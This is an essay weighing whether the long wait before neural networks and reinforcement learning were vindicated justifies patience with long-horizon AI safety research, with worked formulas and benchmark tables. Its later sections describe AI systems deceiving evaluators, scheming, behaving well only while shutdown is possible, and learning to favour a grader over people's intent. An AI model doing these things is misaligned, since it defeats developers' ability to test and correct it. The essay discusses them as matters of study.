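# Long-horizon AI safety research and the precedent of neural networks and reinforcement learning

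## The two machine learning bets and the argument drawn from them

Neural networks and reinforcement learning are two methods of machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs improve from data or experience instead of following rules written by a programmer. Large language models such as ChatGPT depend on both. For much of the late twentieth century, most AI researchers thought little of either method. A few people kept working on them anyway, and in the 2010s a handful of public results convinced the sceptics. Here, a bet counts as vindicated when most informed sceptics accept that it has succeeded.

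Some people who care about AI safety draw a lesson from this history. Part of safety research is slow and abstract, and decades may pass before anyone can show whether it works. A long-horizon bet is a programme that people fund or pursue for many years despite that uncertainty. According to the argument from precedent, neural networks and reinforcement learning were long-horizon bets that succeeded because people were patient, so long-horizon safety research deserves patience too. The strength of this argument depends on what happened in the two cases, and the popular version of the story leaves out some inconvenient facts.

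### Neural networks, reinforcement learning and alignment

A neural network is a program built from many simple units in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the units below it, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds them up, and passes on a number that depends on the total. In a network that classifies pictures, for example, pixel values go in at the bottom and a label such as "cat" comes out at the top. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It compares the network's output with the right answer over many examples and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

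Reinforcement learning is for situations where nobody can supply the right answer. The program, or agent, acts and then receives a reward, a number that reflects how well it is doing. It learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over the long run. ACM (2025), the computing society that gives the Turing Award, explains that the older mathematics of sequential decisions assumed the agent already knew how its environment worked, and that reinforcement learning was new because it dropped this assumption. Reinforcement learning combines easily with neural networks, since a network can learn from the reward.

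Both methods increase capability, meaning what an AI system can do. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend, including when they are highly capable and unsupervised. People also use the word more loosely, and Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three uses: getting a system to carry out its tasks reliably, keeping deployed systems from worsening social problems, and keeping very capable future systems from pursuing goals nobody wants. The phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016 among researchers worried about AI systems taking control, and that worry still motivates most long-horizon safety research.

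### Neural networks from the perceptron to 2012

In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built the Mark I Perceptron, a machine for recognising images, with money from the US military. A 400-pixel camera fed a single layer of 512 adjustable weights, which drove eight outputs, according to Thomas Haigh's *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book showing that a machine with only one layer of weights can recognise only a narrow range of patterns. Extra layers remove the limit, but they create many paths from input to output, which makes it hard to tell which weights should change when the output is wrong.

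The field read the book as a verdict on the whole approach. Geoffrey Hinton, who started graduate work at Edinburgh in 1972, said in *Neural Net Worth*, in Communications of the ACM, that the book had not called neural networks nonsense, but that people took it that way and thought him "completely crazy". Haigh found that neural networks had vanished from AI textbooks by the 1980s. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran attributed much of this to institutions. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran argued that the official verdict was a product of the rise of symbolic AI, the rival approach built on explicit rules and logic, which had its own funding and authorities. On that account, the experts' low opinion of neural networks was weaker evidence against them than it seemed.

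The answer to the question about weights is backpropagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, made famous. They define the total error E as half the sum of the squared differences between the outputs the network gives and the outputs it should give. The network first runs forward to produce its outputs. The procedure then works backward with the chain rule of calculus. It computes how each output unit affects E, from that how each weight feeding the unit affects E, from that how each unit one layer down affects E, and so on to the bottom. Every weight w then changes by

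Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w

where ε sets the size of the step. The demonstrations were tiny. One network learned to tell whether a row of binary inputs was symmetrical, after 1,425 passes through all 64 possible patterns. Another learned 100 of 104 facts about two family trees and then got the other four right. Rumelhart and colleagues credit David Parker and Yann Le Cun (now usually LeCun) with finding variants of the procedure independently.

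Neural networks went in and out of favour over the next 26 years. Excitement rose in the late 1980s, and Haigh writes that computer scientists of the mid-1990s saw them as new and exciting. Bell Labs trained them to read handwritten digits, and in 1996 the technology went into commercial machines for reading cheques. Then interest fell again. In Communications of the ACM, a former sceptic from computer vision recalls the joke that putting "neural networks" in a paper's title lowered its chance of acceptance at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Around 2012, the leading computer vision conference still rejected a paper by LeCun and collaborators because it used neural networks and so, in the reviewers' view, taught nothing about how to design a vision system. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton tell that story in a prologue they later added to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional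 Neural Networks*, the paper on the network with which they won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest. Most of the field switched to neural networks within a year or two of that win.

According to The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, Hinton thought of himself as part of a project that might come to fruition a century later, after his death.

### Reinforcement learning from checkers to Go

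Learning from reward is at least as old an idea in computing as the perceptron. Alan Turing proposed it in 1950, Minsky wrote a thesis on it in 1954, and by 1959 Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a program that taught itself checkers. By the 1970s most AI researchers had moved on to expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's knowledge as rules.

Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton began working together in 1978 on a University of Massachusetts project to test Air Force scientist Harry Klopf's hunch that neurons seek rewards. They had five years of public money and, according to *A Rewarding Line of Work* in Communications of the ACM, no real deliverables beyond a report. Barto calls this "the luxury of being able to be unfashionable". He told Axios for *Pioneers of reinforcement learning named Turing award winners* (2025) that funding was unavailable in some later periods because the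 work was off the current topic.

Their central contribution is temporal-difference learning, and the paper that put it on a formal footing is Sutton (1988), *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*. Suppose a forecaster predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. The ordinary way to learn is to wait for Saturday and compare each day's forecast with the weather. Sutton's way is to compare each forecast with the next one. If Monday's forecast is 50% and Tuesday's is 75%, the forecaster raises the estimate for days like Monday at once, without waiting for the weekend. In symbols, let Pₜ be the prediction at time t, z the final outcome, w the weights behind the prediction, and α the learning rate. The ordinary rule is

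Δw = α (z − Pₜ) ∇Pₜ

and the simplest temporal-difference rule is

Δw = α (Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ) ∇Pₜ

where ∇Pₜ is how the prediction changes as each weight changes. The only difference is that the next prediction stands in for the outcome. This matters a great deal in a game like chess, where the result comes long after the moves that earned it. A move that raises the predicted chance of winning counts as an immediate success.

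Samuel's checkers program had used temporal-difference learning three decades earlier, and Sutton did not claim to have invented it. But nobody understood why it worked, partly because it had only appeared as one part of a larger system. Sutton isolated it and proved that it converges on the right predictions in important special cases. Wide acceptance came much later, after researchers combined reinforcement learning with large neural networks. In 2013 DeepMind, a London AI company, showed a program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen, and in 2016 its AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players.

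### How long each bet waited

Twenty-six years passed between the 1986 paper and ImageNet, and 25 between the 1988 paper and the Atari program. Such figures are typical, but they depend heavily on the starting date.

| Counting from | Wait |
|---|---|
| Perceptron (late 1950s) to ImageNet (2012) | about 54 years |
| Start of Hinton's graduate work (1972) to ImageNet | 40 years |
| Backpropagation paper (1986) to ImageNet | 26 years |
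| Backpropagation paper to commercial cheque reading (1996) | 10 years |
| Samuel's checkers program (1959) to Atari (2013) or Go (2016) | 54 or 57 years |
| Start of Barto and Sutton's collaboration (1978) to Atari or Go | 35 or 38 years |
| Temporal-difference paper (1988) to Atari or Go | 25 or 28 years |

1986 and 1988 are reasonable dates from which to measure the wait, because the core methods were in print by then and much of what was still missing was better machines. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton write in the prologue to their ImageNet paper that deep networks disappointed in the 1980s because they lacked labelled data and computing power. People can make the wait look heroic by counting from the perceptron, or ordinary by stopping at the cheque readers. The ten-year wait for the cheque readers is often left out, though it shows that backpropagation was in commercial use well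 before the field respected it.

### Which safety research is a long-horizon bet

The clearest case is agent foundations, which is mathematical and philosophical research on what goals, decisions and agency are. Its practitioners hope it will underpin alignment. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) has agent foundations and decision theory in mind when he defends work with "no hope at all of becoming practical for decades", at least if humans have to do all of it. Other alignment theory also belongs in this group. For example, Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment team, has been trying to build a mathematics of "heuristic arguments", which would explain a network's behaviour rigorously but without proof.

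Interpretability, the attempt to explain what happens inside a trained neural network, is harder to classify. Nesov counts the interpretability of language models as work that could plausibly be useful soon. That seems right for a tool that helps a developer spot a suspicious answer, but wrong for more ambitious work. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* sets out a programme "to fully understand how neural networks work" and contrasts it with the more pragmatic approaches that some of its author's colleagues have moved to. Full explanation is a long-horizon bet, even though the attempt produces tools that are useful sooner.

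The history of neural networks also has no bearing on whether to fund the repair of faults in current models. If a company trains a chatbot to follow instructions more closely or to invent fewer facts, it can measure fairly soon whether the training worked. This work may be very valuable, but nobody has to wait long for its results.

### The argument from precedent

The pioneers drew the general lesson themselves. Hinton told CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation that backed neural networks, that basic research often has no effect "for many, many years" and that governments should fund it all the same. Barto's advice to young computer scientists is to follow their own interests whatever the rest of the field thinks. Applied to safety, the argument runs like this:

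1. Most experts thought neural networks and reinforcement learning were poor bets.
2. Both succeeded because some people persisted anyway.
3. Long-horizon safety research is in a similar position today.
4. So long-horizon safety research deserves similar patience.

Most experts did have a low opinion of the two methods, except during the good years around 1990, but it is less clear that they were being unreasonable. *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, an essay on the habits of the field, notes the view that the low interest of the 1980s and 1990s was a prudent response to the evidence then available. This view is hard to reconcile with Olazaran's account. The difference matters because if rival institutions suppressed a good idea, a field's scorn may be a poor guide to an idea's merit in general, but if the experts judged sensibly and were unlucky, there is no standing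 bias for a contrarian to exploit.

Persistence deserves only part of the credit for the deep learning boom. *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* gives equal credit to two other unorthodox projects, the ImageNet dataset and the Nvidia software that let graphics chips run general computations. Several people also discovered backpropagation independently, which suggests that if one group had given up, another would probably have succeeded, perhaps some years later. The people who persisted may also have been right partly by accident. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* points out that they chose neural networks for their resemblance to the brain, which is probably not why neural networks work. Somebody had to keep working on the methods for the 2012 breakthrough to happen when it did, but that work could not succeed until the data and chips were available.

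The argument depends most on the claim that safety research is in a similar position, which is also its weakest claim. There are real similarities, since safety research is also the work of a small group that has no results yet and has not impressed the wider field. But *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* uses the same history to argue against alignment theory. It says that basically all progress in deep learning came from experiment, "often via dumb hacks and intuitions", and that progress in alignment will probably come the same way. On this reading, the precedent favours experiments on real models and counts against Christiano's mathematics.

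One answer is that a field needs theory eventually. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* compares an AI field without scientific theories to epidemiology without genetics, and holds that scepticism about theories in general is a bad long-term bet. Reinforcement learning also supports the case for theory better than neural networks do, since Sutton's 1988 paper was largely theoretical. But Sutton was explaining a method that had been used to play checkers since the 1950s. Agent foundations has no working method to explain, so even the reinforcement learning precedent fits it only loosely.

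Even if the premises hold well enough, "deserves patience" could mean two things. The weaker conclusion is that expert scorn does not refute a research programme, and one case is enough to establish that. The stronger conclusion is that the programme is likely to succeed. The two cases are close to useless on their own as support for this, because it depends on how often scorned programmes succeed. Two successes would be remarkable out of four such programmes but not out of four hundred, and the story of Hinton, Barto and Sutton would be the same either way.

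People easily move from one conclusion to the other. Hinton's own advice, as Communications of the ACM reports it, is that if your intuitions are good you should follow them, and if they are bad it doesn't matter what you do. This may be fine for a researcher with one career and one conviction, but it doesn't help a funder choosing among fifty researchers with different convictions. The funder needs to know which intuitions are bad, because money spent on those could have gone elsewhere. A funder could reasonably accept only the weak conclusion and still pay for the research, on the grounds that solving alignment would be valuable enough to justify a small chance of success. The case for funding would then rest on that value, and the precedent would only have removed an objection.

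There are three further objections to the comparison itself. Sceptics came to accept neural networks and reinforcement learning because these methods passed public tests of capability, and alignment may have no comparable test. Research on the two methods also had no deadline, whereas powerful AI may arrive before slow safety research matures. Finally, choosing precedents only from successful programmes makes patience look worthwhile, regardless of how many patient programmes failed.

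## What made the capability tests convincing

A decisive test is a test whose result settles, for supporters and sceptics alike, whether an approach works. A test is decisive if it meets five conditions:

1. Supporters and sceptics agree on the task and the scoring before anyone knows the result.
2. The task is close to the thing people want, so that success means something outside the test.
3. Rivals can repeat the result.
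4. Failure is cheap, so that many people can try and a bad score does little harm.
5. Sceptics accept the outcome.

The first four conditions give sceptics good reasons to change their minds. The fifth is about whether they do, which nobody can check in advance. The famous successes of neural networks and reinforcement learning meet the conditions fairly well, but some earlier successes met several of them and persuaded hardly anyone.

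### ImageNet in 2012

Programs in the ImageNet contest had to identify what a photograph showed. The organisers collected pictures from Flickr and search engines, and people labelled each picture with one of 1,000 categories, as Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The 2012 edition had 1,431,167 labelled images. Entrants trained their programs on most of these, then submitted the programs' guesses for a set of test images whose labels the organisers kept secret.

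A photograph labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, so each program could make five guesses per image. The top-5 error is the share of test images for which none of the five was right:

error = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ dᵢⱼ

where N is the number of test images and dᵢⱼ is 0 if guess j for image i matches the label and 1 if it doesn't.

In the 2012 ImageNet contest, the network built by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton had an error of 16.4% when trained only on the images the organisers supplied. The figure people usually quote, 15.3%, is for a version also trained on other ImageNet pictures. The runner-up, a University of Tokyo team using hand-designed image features, got 26.2% on the supplied data. On a fair comparison, then, the gap was 9.8 percentage points, which was very large for this contest. The winning error had fallen only from 28.2% to 25.8% between 2010 and 2011, and the Tokyo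 team did slightly worse than the 2011 winner, although the categories had changed a little in between.

The contest met the first condition unusually well. The organisers published the rules and kept the answers secret. They had also tried two other scoring methods, one that allowed a single guess and one that treated mistaking a dog for a container ship as worse than confusing two breeds of dog. All three methods ranked the entries in the same order. At least one prominent sceptic had already said what evidence would be convincing. Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher, recalls in Communications of the ACM telling Hinton that the field would want results on the real-world datasets it already used.

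Teams also lost little when an attempt failed. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that training the winning network took five to six days on two graphics cards. In 2014, one team's entry had an error of 99.5%, exactly what five random guesses among 1,000 categories would give, and the only consequence was that the team finished last.

The contest got the sceptics' attention, but their own experiments persuaded them, and this took longer than most accounts suggest. Malik attended the workshop where the team presented its results, and remembers that the audience was impressed but still arguing. People questioned whether other groups could reproduce the success and whether it would carry over to object detection, where a program must also find where each object is. They also asked why the training procedure should find good solutions, since it finds only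 ones that are better than their near neighbours. Sceptics and believers went back to their laboratories to find out. Within a year or two, other researchers had adapted the network to detect objects and had reached the best results so far on PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark. The vast majority of ImageNet entries in 2013 used deep networks. Oxford's team, a rival that repeated the result, reduced its error from 27.0% with hand-designed features in 2012 to 7.3% with a deep network in 2014.

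### Atari and Go

Sceptics of reinforcement learning had a different objection. Researchers had shown mathematically that combining it with neural networks could make the learning diverge, meaning that the predictions keep getting worse instead of settling down. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) says that most of the field had therefore turned to simpler, linear methods. The program it describes, from DeepMind, combined the two despite this risk.

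The program learns a function Q(s, a), which predicts the total future reward from taking action a when the recent screens look like s. After each move it adjusts Q(s, a) towards

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward it has just received, s′ is what the screen shows next, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. This is Sutton's temporal-difference idea again. To keep the learning stable, the program stores its past moves and trains on random samples of them. Mnih and colleagues had no proof that this would converge, but they saw no divergence in any of their experiments.

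They tested the program on seven Atari games, using a public set of games and a scoring method that other researchers had proposed. The network, the learning algorithm and almost all the settings were the same for every game, and the program saw only the pixels and the score. It beat all earlier approaches on six games and a human expert on three. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, about the 2015 version, gives a scale for such comparisons on which random play is 0% and a professional human tester is 100%. On the same scale, with the 2013 expert as 100%, the first seven games look like this:

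| Game | Random play | Program | Human expert | Program on the human scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q\*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

The average of the last column is about 143%, mainly because of Breakout, so it would be true to say that the program was well above human level on average, even though it lost to the human on four of the seven games. The human expert had also played each game for only about two hours.

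In 2015 DeepMind extended the test to 49 games. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, overstates the result by crediting the program with human-level play on all 49. It also notes that games with long stretches without reward, such as Montezuma's Revenge, remained a problem. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) says that earlier programs had good averages because they did outstandingly on many games, but did very poorly on some of the hardest. The Agent57 program was the first using deep reinforcement learning to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual set, seven years after the first Atari paper.

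AlphaGo had a simpler test, a five-game match in Seoul in March 2016 against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, which it won 4–1. The match was convincing because nobody could dispute the rules of Go or Lee's strength as an opponent. But AlphaGo also used tree search (looking ahead through possible moves) and had learned from records of human games, so the match did not show how much reinforcement learning had contributed to the win. DeepMind addressed this in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself and beat the 2016 version by 100 games to none.

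### TD-Gammon and the cheque readers

It is tempting to call these victories unambiguous and leave it there. But reinforcement learning had already had a spectacular success two decades earlier. TD-Gammon was a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself, starting from random moves and using Sutton's temporal-difference rule. With nothing but the raw board position to go on, it reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games. Adding some hand-designed features made it much better. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, reports three sets of games against top human players:

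| Version | Games | Points lost overall | Points lost per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | 51 | 13 | 0.25 |
| 2.0 (1992) | 38 | 7 | 0.18 |
| 2.1 | 40 | 1 | 0.03 |

The opponent in the last set was Bill Robertie, a former world champion, who trailed until the final game. Robertie thought the program would be the favourite against any human over a long session, because it never got tired or careless.

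This was an excellent test of strength at backgammon because the rules were fixed, the opponents were the best available, and other researchers repeated the result. It still didn't convince the field. The same method did less well on chess, Go and checkers, and according to Mnih and colleagues, the belief that TD-Gammon was a special case became widespread.

The sceptics had evidence for this. Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, trained a similar network without the temporal-difference rule. They started with every weight at zero, made a slightly altered copy, and had the two play a few games. If the copy won enough of them, they moved the original 5% of the way towards it, then repeated the process. After about 100,000 rounds of this crude procedure, the network won 40% of its games against a moderately good backgammon program. Pollack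 and Blair attributed much of this success to backgammon itself. Dice push a self-taught player into positions it would never otherwise explore, every game eventually ends, and a late roll can reverse who is winning, so even a weak player sometimes gets useful feedback.

Their experiment shows that backgammon suits learning programs, but it doesn't show that TD-Gammon's method was unimportant. Their program lost 60% of its games to a moderately good program, whereas TD-Gammon lost to a former world champion by only one point over 40 games. TD-Gammon's method had disappointed on other games, including Go, and the sceptics were right that success at one game couldn't establish a general method. But they were wrong to infer that the method wouldn't generalise. When DeepMind returned to the problem, it started from TD-Gammon's design and used one network design with nearly identical settings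 for several games, which was direct evidence that the approach could work beyond backgammon.

The Bell Labs cheque readers had more customers but no more influence on researchers. According to Communications of the ACM, they grew out of work on digit recognition that began in the mid-1980s, with training data from the US Postal Service, which wanted to read ZIP codes. They passed field trials before they went on sale, and those trials tested almost exactly what banks wanted a machine to do, which was read cheques. Vision researchers, however, wanted a machine that recognised objects in general. There are only ten digits, and Malik writes that the field regarded the standard collection of handwritten digits as a "toy" dataset.

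In 2009, Hinton and two graduate students at Microsoft used neural networks to match, in a few months, a speech recognition system that the company had worked on for more than a decade. One of Hinton's students then took the approach to Google, which soon put it on Android phones. Anyone who followed speech research closely had good reason to take neural networks seriously three years before the ImageNet result.

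Set against the five conditions, the cases look roughly like this:

| Case | Agreed before | Close to the thing wanted | Repeatable by rivals | Cheap to fail | Accepted by sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a year or two |
| Atari | Mostly, though DeepMind chose the first seven games | Partly | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| AlphaGo | Yes | For Go, yes | Yes, later | Yes, apart from embarrassment | Yes |
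| TD-Gammon | Yes | For backgammon, yes | In backgammon only | Yes | No |
| Cheque reading | By the buyers | For banks, yes | Not much tried by sceptics | In trials, yes | No |

TD-Gammon and the cheque readers fell short mainly on the second condition, because sceptics could always say that the task was special. That judgement was partly a matter of taste, since the sceptics decided which tasks counted. A research programme can therefore be right, and can pass a fair test, long before it is vindicated. This is some comfort to anyone doing long-horizon research, though a funder could also have noticed at the time that the programme had passed a fair test.

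### Whether the idea, the hardware or the data won

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton credited much of their 2012 contest result to the ImageNet dataset, which they called "the essential missing ingredient", and they expected their results to improve simply with faster chips and more images. One could therefore argue that the contest showed the value of data and hardware, and that the neural network was incidental.

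The 2012 winner beat its rivals because of its method. The rivals had the same pictures and access to similar hardware. A team from Amsterdam had trained its entry on a graphics chip in 2011 and finished with an error of 31.0%.

Data and hardware explain why neural networks won in 2012 and not in 1990. Malik thinks the main features of the design had hardly changed since the 1980s. Some new techniques did matter. A simpler formula for each unit's output let a small test network reach a given level of accuracy six times faster, and dropout, which randomly switches off half the units in some layers during training, stopped the network from memorising its examples. But even with these techniques, a network with 60 million adjustable weights needs an enormous number of examples, and nobody had that many in 1990.

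The 2012 ImageNet contest showed that a trained network beats hand-designed features when it has enough labelled data and computing power. The pioneers had been working on more than that. Malik recalls that they put much of their effort in the 1990s and 2000s into unsupervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled data, and that it did little for them on the benchmarks other people cared about. The winning network did not use it. Unsupervised learning succeeded later, with language models, but a funder who had backed the pioneers in 2005 for their research plan would have been right about the people and the general approach, and wrong about what would win the test. ImageNet is therefore better evidence for patience with a group of researchers than for patience with a particular plan.

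### What the tests left open

Winning the contest did not show that the networks understood anything. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported a network with a top-5 error of 4.94%, just below the 5.1% that a trained human annotator scored on a sample of 1,500 test images. The paper warned that this did not make machine vision better than human vision in general. People made mistakes partly because they couldn't tell apart the dataset's 120 kinds of dog, or didn't know that a category existed, and a machine has a big advantage on both counts. By 2017 the winning error was 2.25% and the organisers had retired the task, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

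People also didn't learn why the networks worked so well. Reviewers had rejected LeCun's paper for teaching them nothing about vision. ImageNet didn't answer that objection, but most people stopped seeing it as a reason to reject a method that worked. Malik was content to leave the explanation to theoreticians "while experimentalists forge ahead", and Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, finds that capability has stayed ahead of understanding ever since.

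Hinton and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, but they disagree about what that work has achieved. Nguyen notes that Hinton believes large language models understand language the way people do, while LeCun has said that current systems are less intelligent than a house cat. Nguyen thinks the two use "intelligence" to mean different things, and that the standard for it has tended to change whenever a system met the old one. The disagreement persists even though models now solve research-level problems in mathematics.

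The contests were decisive because people could count wrong labels without defining vision, and see who had won at Go without defining intelligence. Instead of disputing a definition, sceptics could try to achieve a lower error rate. This complicates the argument from precedent, because the methods were vindicated only on questions that people could turn into scored contests.

### Whether anyone could have named the test in 1995

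A defender of long-horizon safety research can rightly reply that the lack of an agreed test for alignment today does not by itself make the field different from neural networks in 1995. Supporters of neural networks could not have told a sceptic then that a contest with 1,000 categories of photograph would settle the matter in 2012, however obvious that test looks now. ImageNet, the dataset behind the contest, did not exist until 2009, and *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes how little attention it got at first. Its creator, Fei-Fei Li, had to ignore people who doubted that so many pictures would help. If funders in 1995 had insisted on seeing the decisive test before paying for the research, neural networks would have got nothing.

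The reply is right about the contest but too strong about the kind of test. In 1995 people already knew roughly what success would look like, and anyone could have proposed showing a program new photographs and counting how often it named the object correctly. Only the pictures and the computing power were missing. Labelling a million photographs was daunting for a small research group, but people could be hired to do it, and the organisers eventually hired them online.

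The reply is even weaker for reinforcement learning. In 1995, Tesauro wrote that researchers had regarded board games as an ideal testing ground since the earliest days of the field, because the measures of performance were "clear-cut and well defined". A supporter of reinforcement learning could have named the test that AlphaGo later passed, and lacked only a program good enough to pass it.

In 1995, nobody had yet found the test for object recognition, but such a test was possible to run. Anyone could see the property by looking at a photograph, and a wrong answer did no harm. The obstacles were money, effort and slow computers, all of which people could overcome with time. Time alone doesn't help if a test cannot be run, as would be the case if people could observe the property only in circumstances too dangerous to create, or if success and failure looked the same from outside.

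A test may seem impossible only because nobody has worked out how to do it, so a funder shouldn't dismiss a programme merely because its supporters can't describe a decisive test. But it is reasonable to ask them what success would look like with unlimited money and computing power. Supporters of neural networks and reinforcement learning could have answered that in 1995. For alignment, the answer depends on whether anyone can find out, before a failure does serious damage, how a highly capable system behaves unsupervised.

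## Why alignment may have no decisive test

AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol showed that a program could beat a top Go player. One match was enough because a single example proves an existence claim, a claim that something can happen. Terrible play the following week would not have disproved it.

A developer who calls a system safe means that, in any situation it is likely to encounter, it won't do certain things, such as deceive its users or disable the software that monitors it. A single counterexample disproves this claim, but no number of good results can prove it, because the system may fail in the next situation.

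### What 10,000 clean trials are worth

Good results are still evidence, and it is possible to work out how much. Suppose a developer gives a system 10,000 realistic tasks and it never misbehaves. If it misbehaves on each task with probability p, the chance of a clean record is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰

This chance is 5% when p is about 0.0003, and smaller for any larger p. The developer can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the system misbehaves at most about 3 times in 10,000. After n clean trials, the bound is roughly 3/n. Drug researchers call this the rule of three. Regulators require it when a trial finds no cases of a particular side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding from zero cases that the drug is harmless.

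If people use the system a million times a day, a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 allows 300 failures a day. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies the same multiplication to language models, and notes that models with similar benchmark scores can differ by an order of magnitude in expected failures. The true rate could be zero, but 10,000 trials can't show that. The developer would need 3 million clean trials to lower the bound to one failure a day, and about 1.1 billion to lower it to one a year.

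How much this matters depends on how bad each failure is. Three hundred rude replies a day would be a nuisance, while one successful attempt to escape human control could be a catastrophe. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, separates two easily confused differences between alignment and mainstream AI research. Mainstream researchers show what a system can do, but alignment researchers must show what nobody can make it do. Alignment researchers also have to worry about the worst case, whereas mainstream results are mostly reported as average performance. The network that won ImageNet in 2012 was considered a triumph even though it got about one photograph in six wrong. Navaie argues that for a safety claim, the 0.1% of cases that failed are more informative than a score of 99.9%.

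The bound also assumes that the trials resemble real use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that real queries are far more numerous than test queries and may also be more likely to cause failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), a language model reworded harmful requests in 25 ways that kept the meaning, and the probability of a harmful answer sometimes shifted by several orders of magnitude. A developer who has bounded the failure rate on one set of questions may therefore know little about the failure rate on the same questions worded differently.

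### Systems that behave differently when tested

More trials, and more realistic ones, would reduce these problems, but they would not help if the system misbehaves only when it judges that nobody is checking. In that case, however many tests the system passes, the results put a bound on how often it misbehaves during tests but not on how often it misbehaves in use.

In 2015, for example, the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen had programmed engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxides.

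*AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, a 2022 Cold Takes essay by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, contrasts AI safety with ordinary car safety. Carmakers crash test cars, drive them where there is little traffic, and recall them if something goes wrong. The crash tests predict real crashes fairly well, and a mistake typically causes a handful of accidents. Karnofsky thinks most AI capability research works this way too, as does some safety work, such as checking whether a chatbot uses toxic language. But he sees four problems with testing whether an AI system might pursue its own aims and hide them.

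The Lance Armstrong problem is named after the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times while seeming unusually clean. Suppose researchers change how they train a system and then catch it deceiving them less often. The new training may have made the system more honest, better at deception, or better at judging when it would get caught. Researchers who only count the deceptions they catch can't tell which happened.

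Shakespeare's King Lear learns what his daughters think of him only after he has given them his kingdom. Similarly, an AI system might behave well as long as people can shut it down, and differently once they can't. Nobody can test this cleanly, because a real test would mean giving the system the power to resist being shut down. Volkswagen fitted cars with a device that switched on emissions controls during tests. Karnofsky guesses that regulators caught this by testing cars on real roads and by understanding the device, but both methods may be impossible with an AI system.

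The lab mice problem was that the AI systems of 2022 weren't capable enough to show the deception researchers wanted to study, so working with them was like studying human medicine on mice. This point is now the most dated. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reported that leading models, in controlled tests, showed behaviour consistent with scheming, which means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing something else. Karnofsky expected the problem to be temporary, and worried that companies would be moving very quickly by the time it went away.

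Karnofsky compares the last problem to first contact with extraterrestrials. AI systems far more capable than people might reason or coordinate in ways nobody anticipated, and methods that had worked until then could fail without any sign.

These four problems are not equally well supported. The King Lear problem needs hardly any evidence, since it follows from what a test would involve. The first contact problem is speculative, and Karnofsky is not confident about it in either direction. The Lance Armstrong problem is the one researchers can investigate now.

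### Models that side with their grader

AI companies train models on coding tasks, using a program called a grader to score each answer. A model might learn to do what its users and developers want, or it might learn to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what people want, the two kinds of model behave identically.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, so that it came to believe the claims in them. They did this rather than describe the grader in the prompt because a capable model may disbelieve such a description or recognise it as a test. The documents described only what people and graders prefer, not how AI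 models behave, so that the model would have no behaviour to imitate.

They made two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader prefers some feature f, and that another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is

gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite)

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The documents need to include a second party because, in early attempts that described only one party's preference, the models tended to infer that everyone else wanted the same thing.

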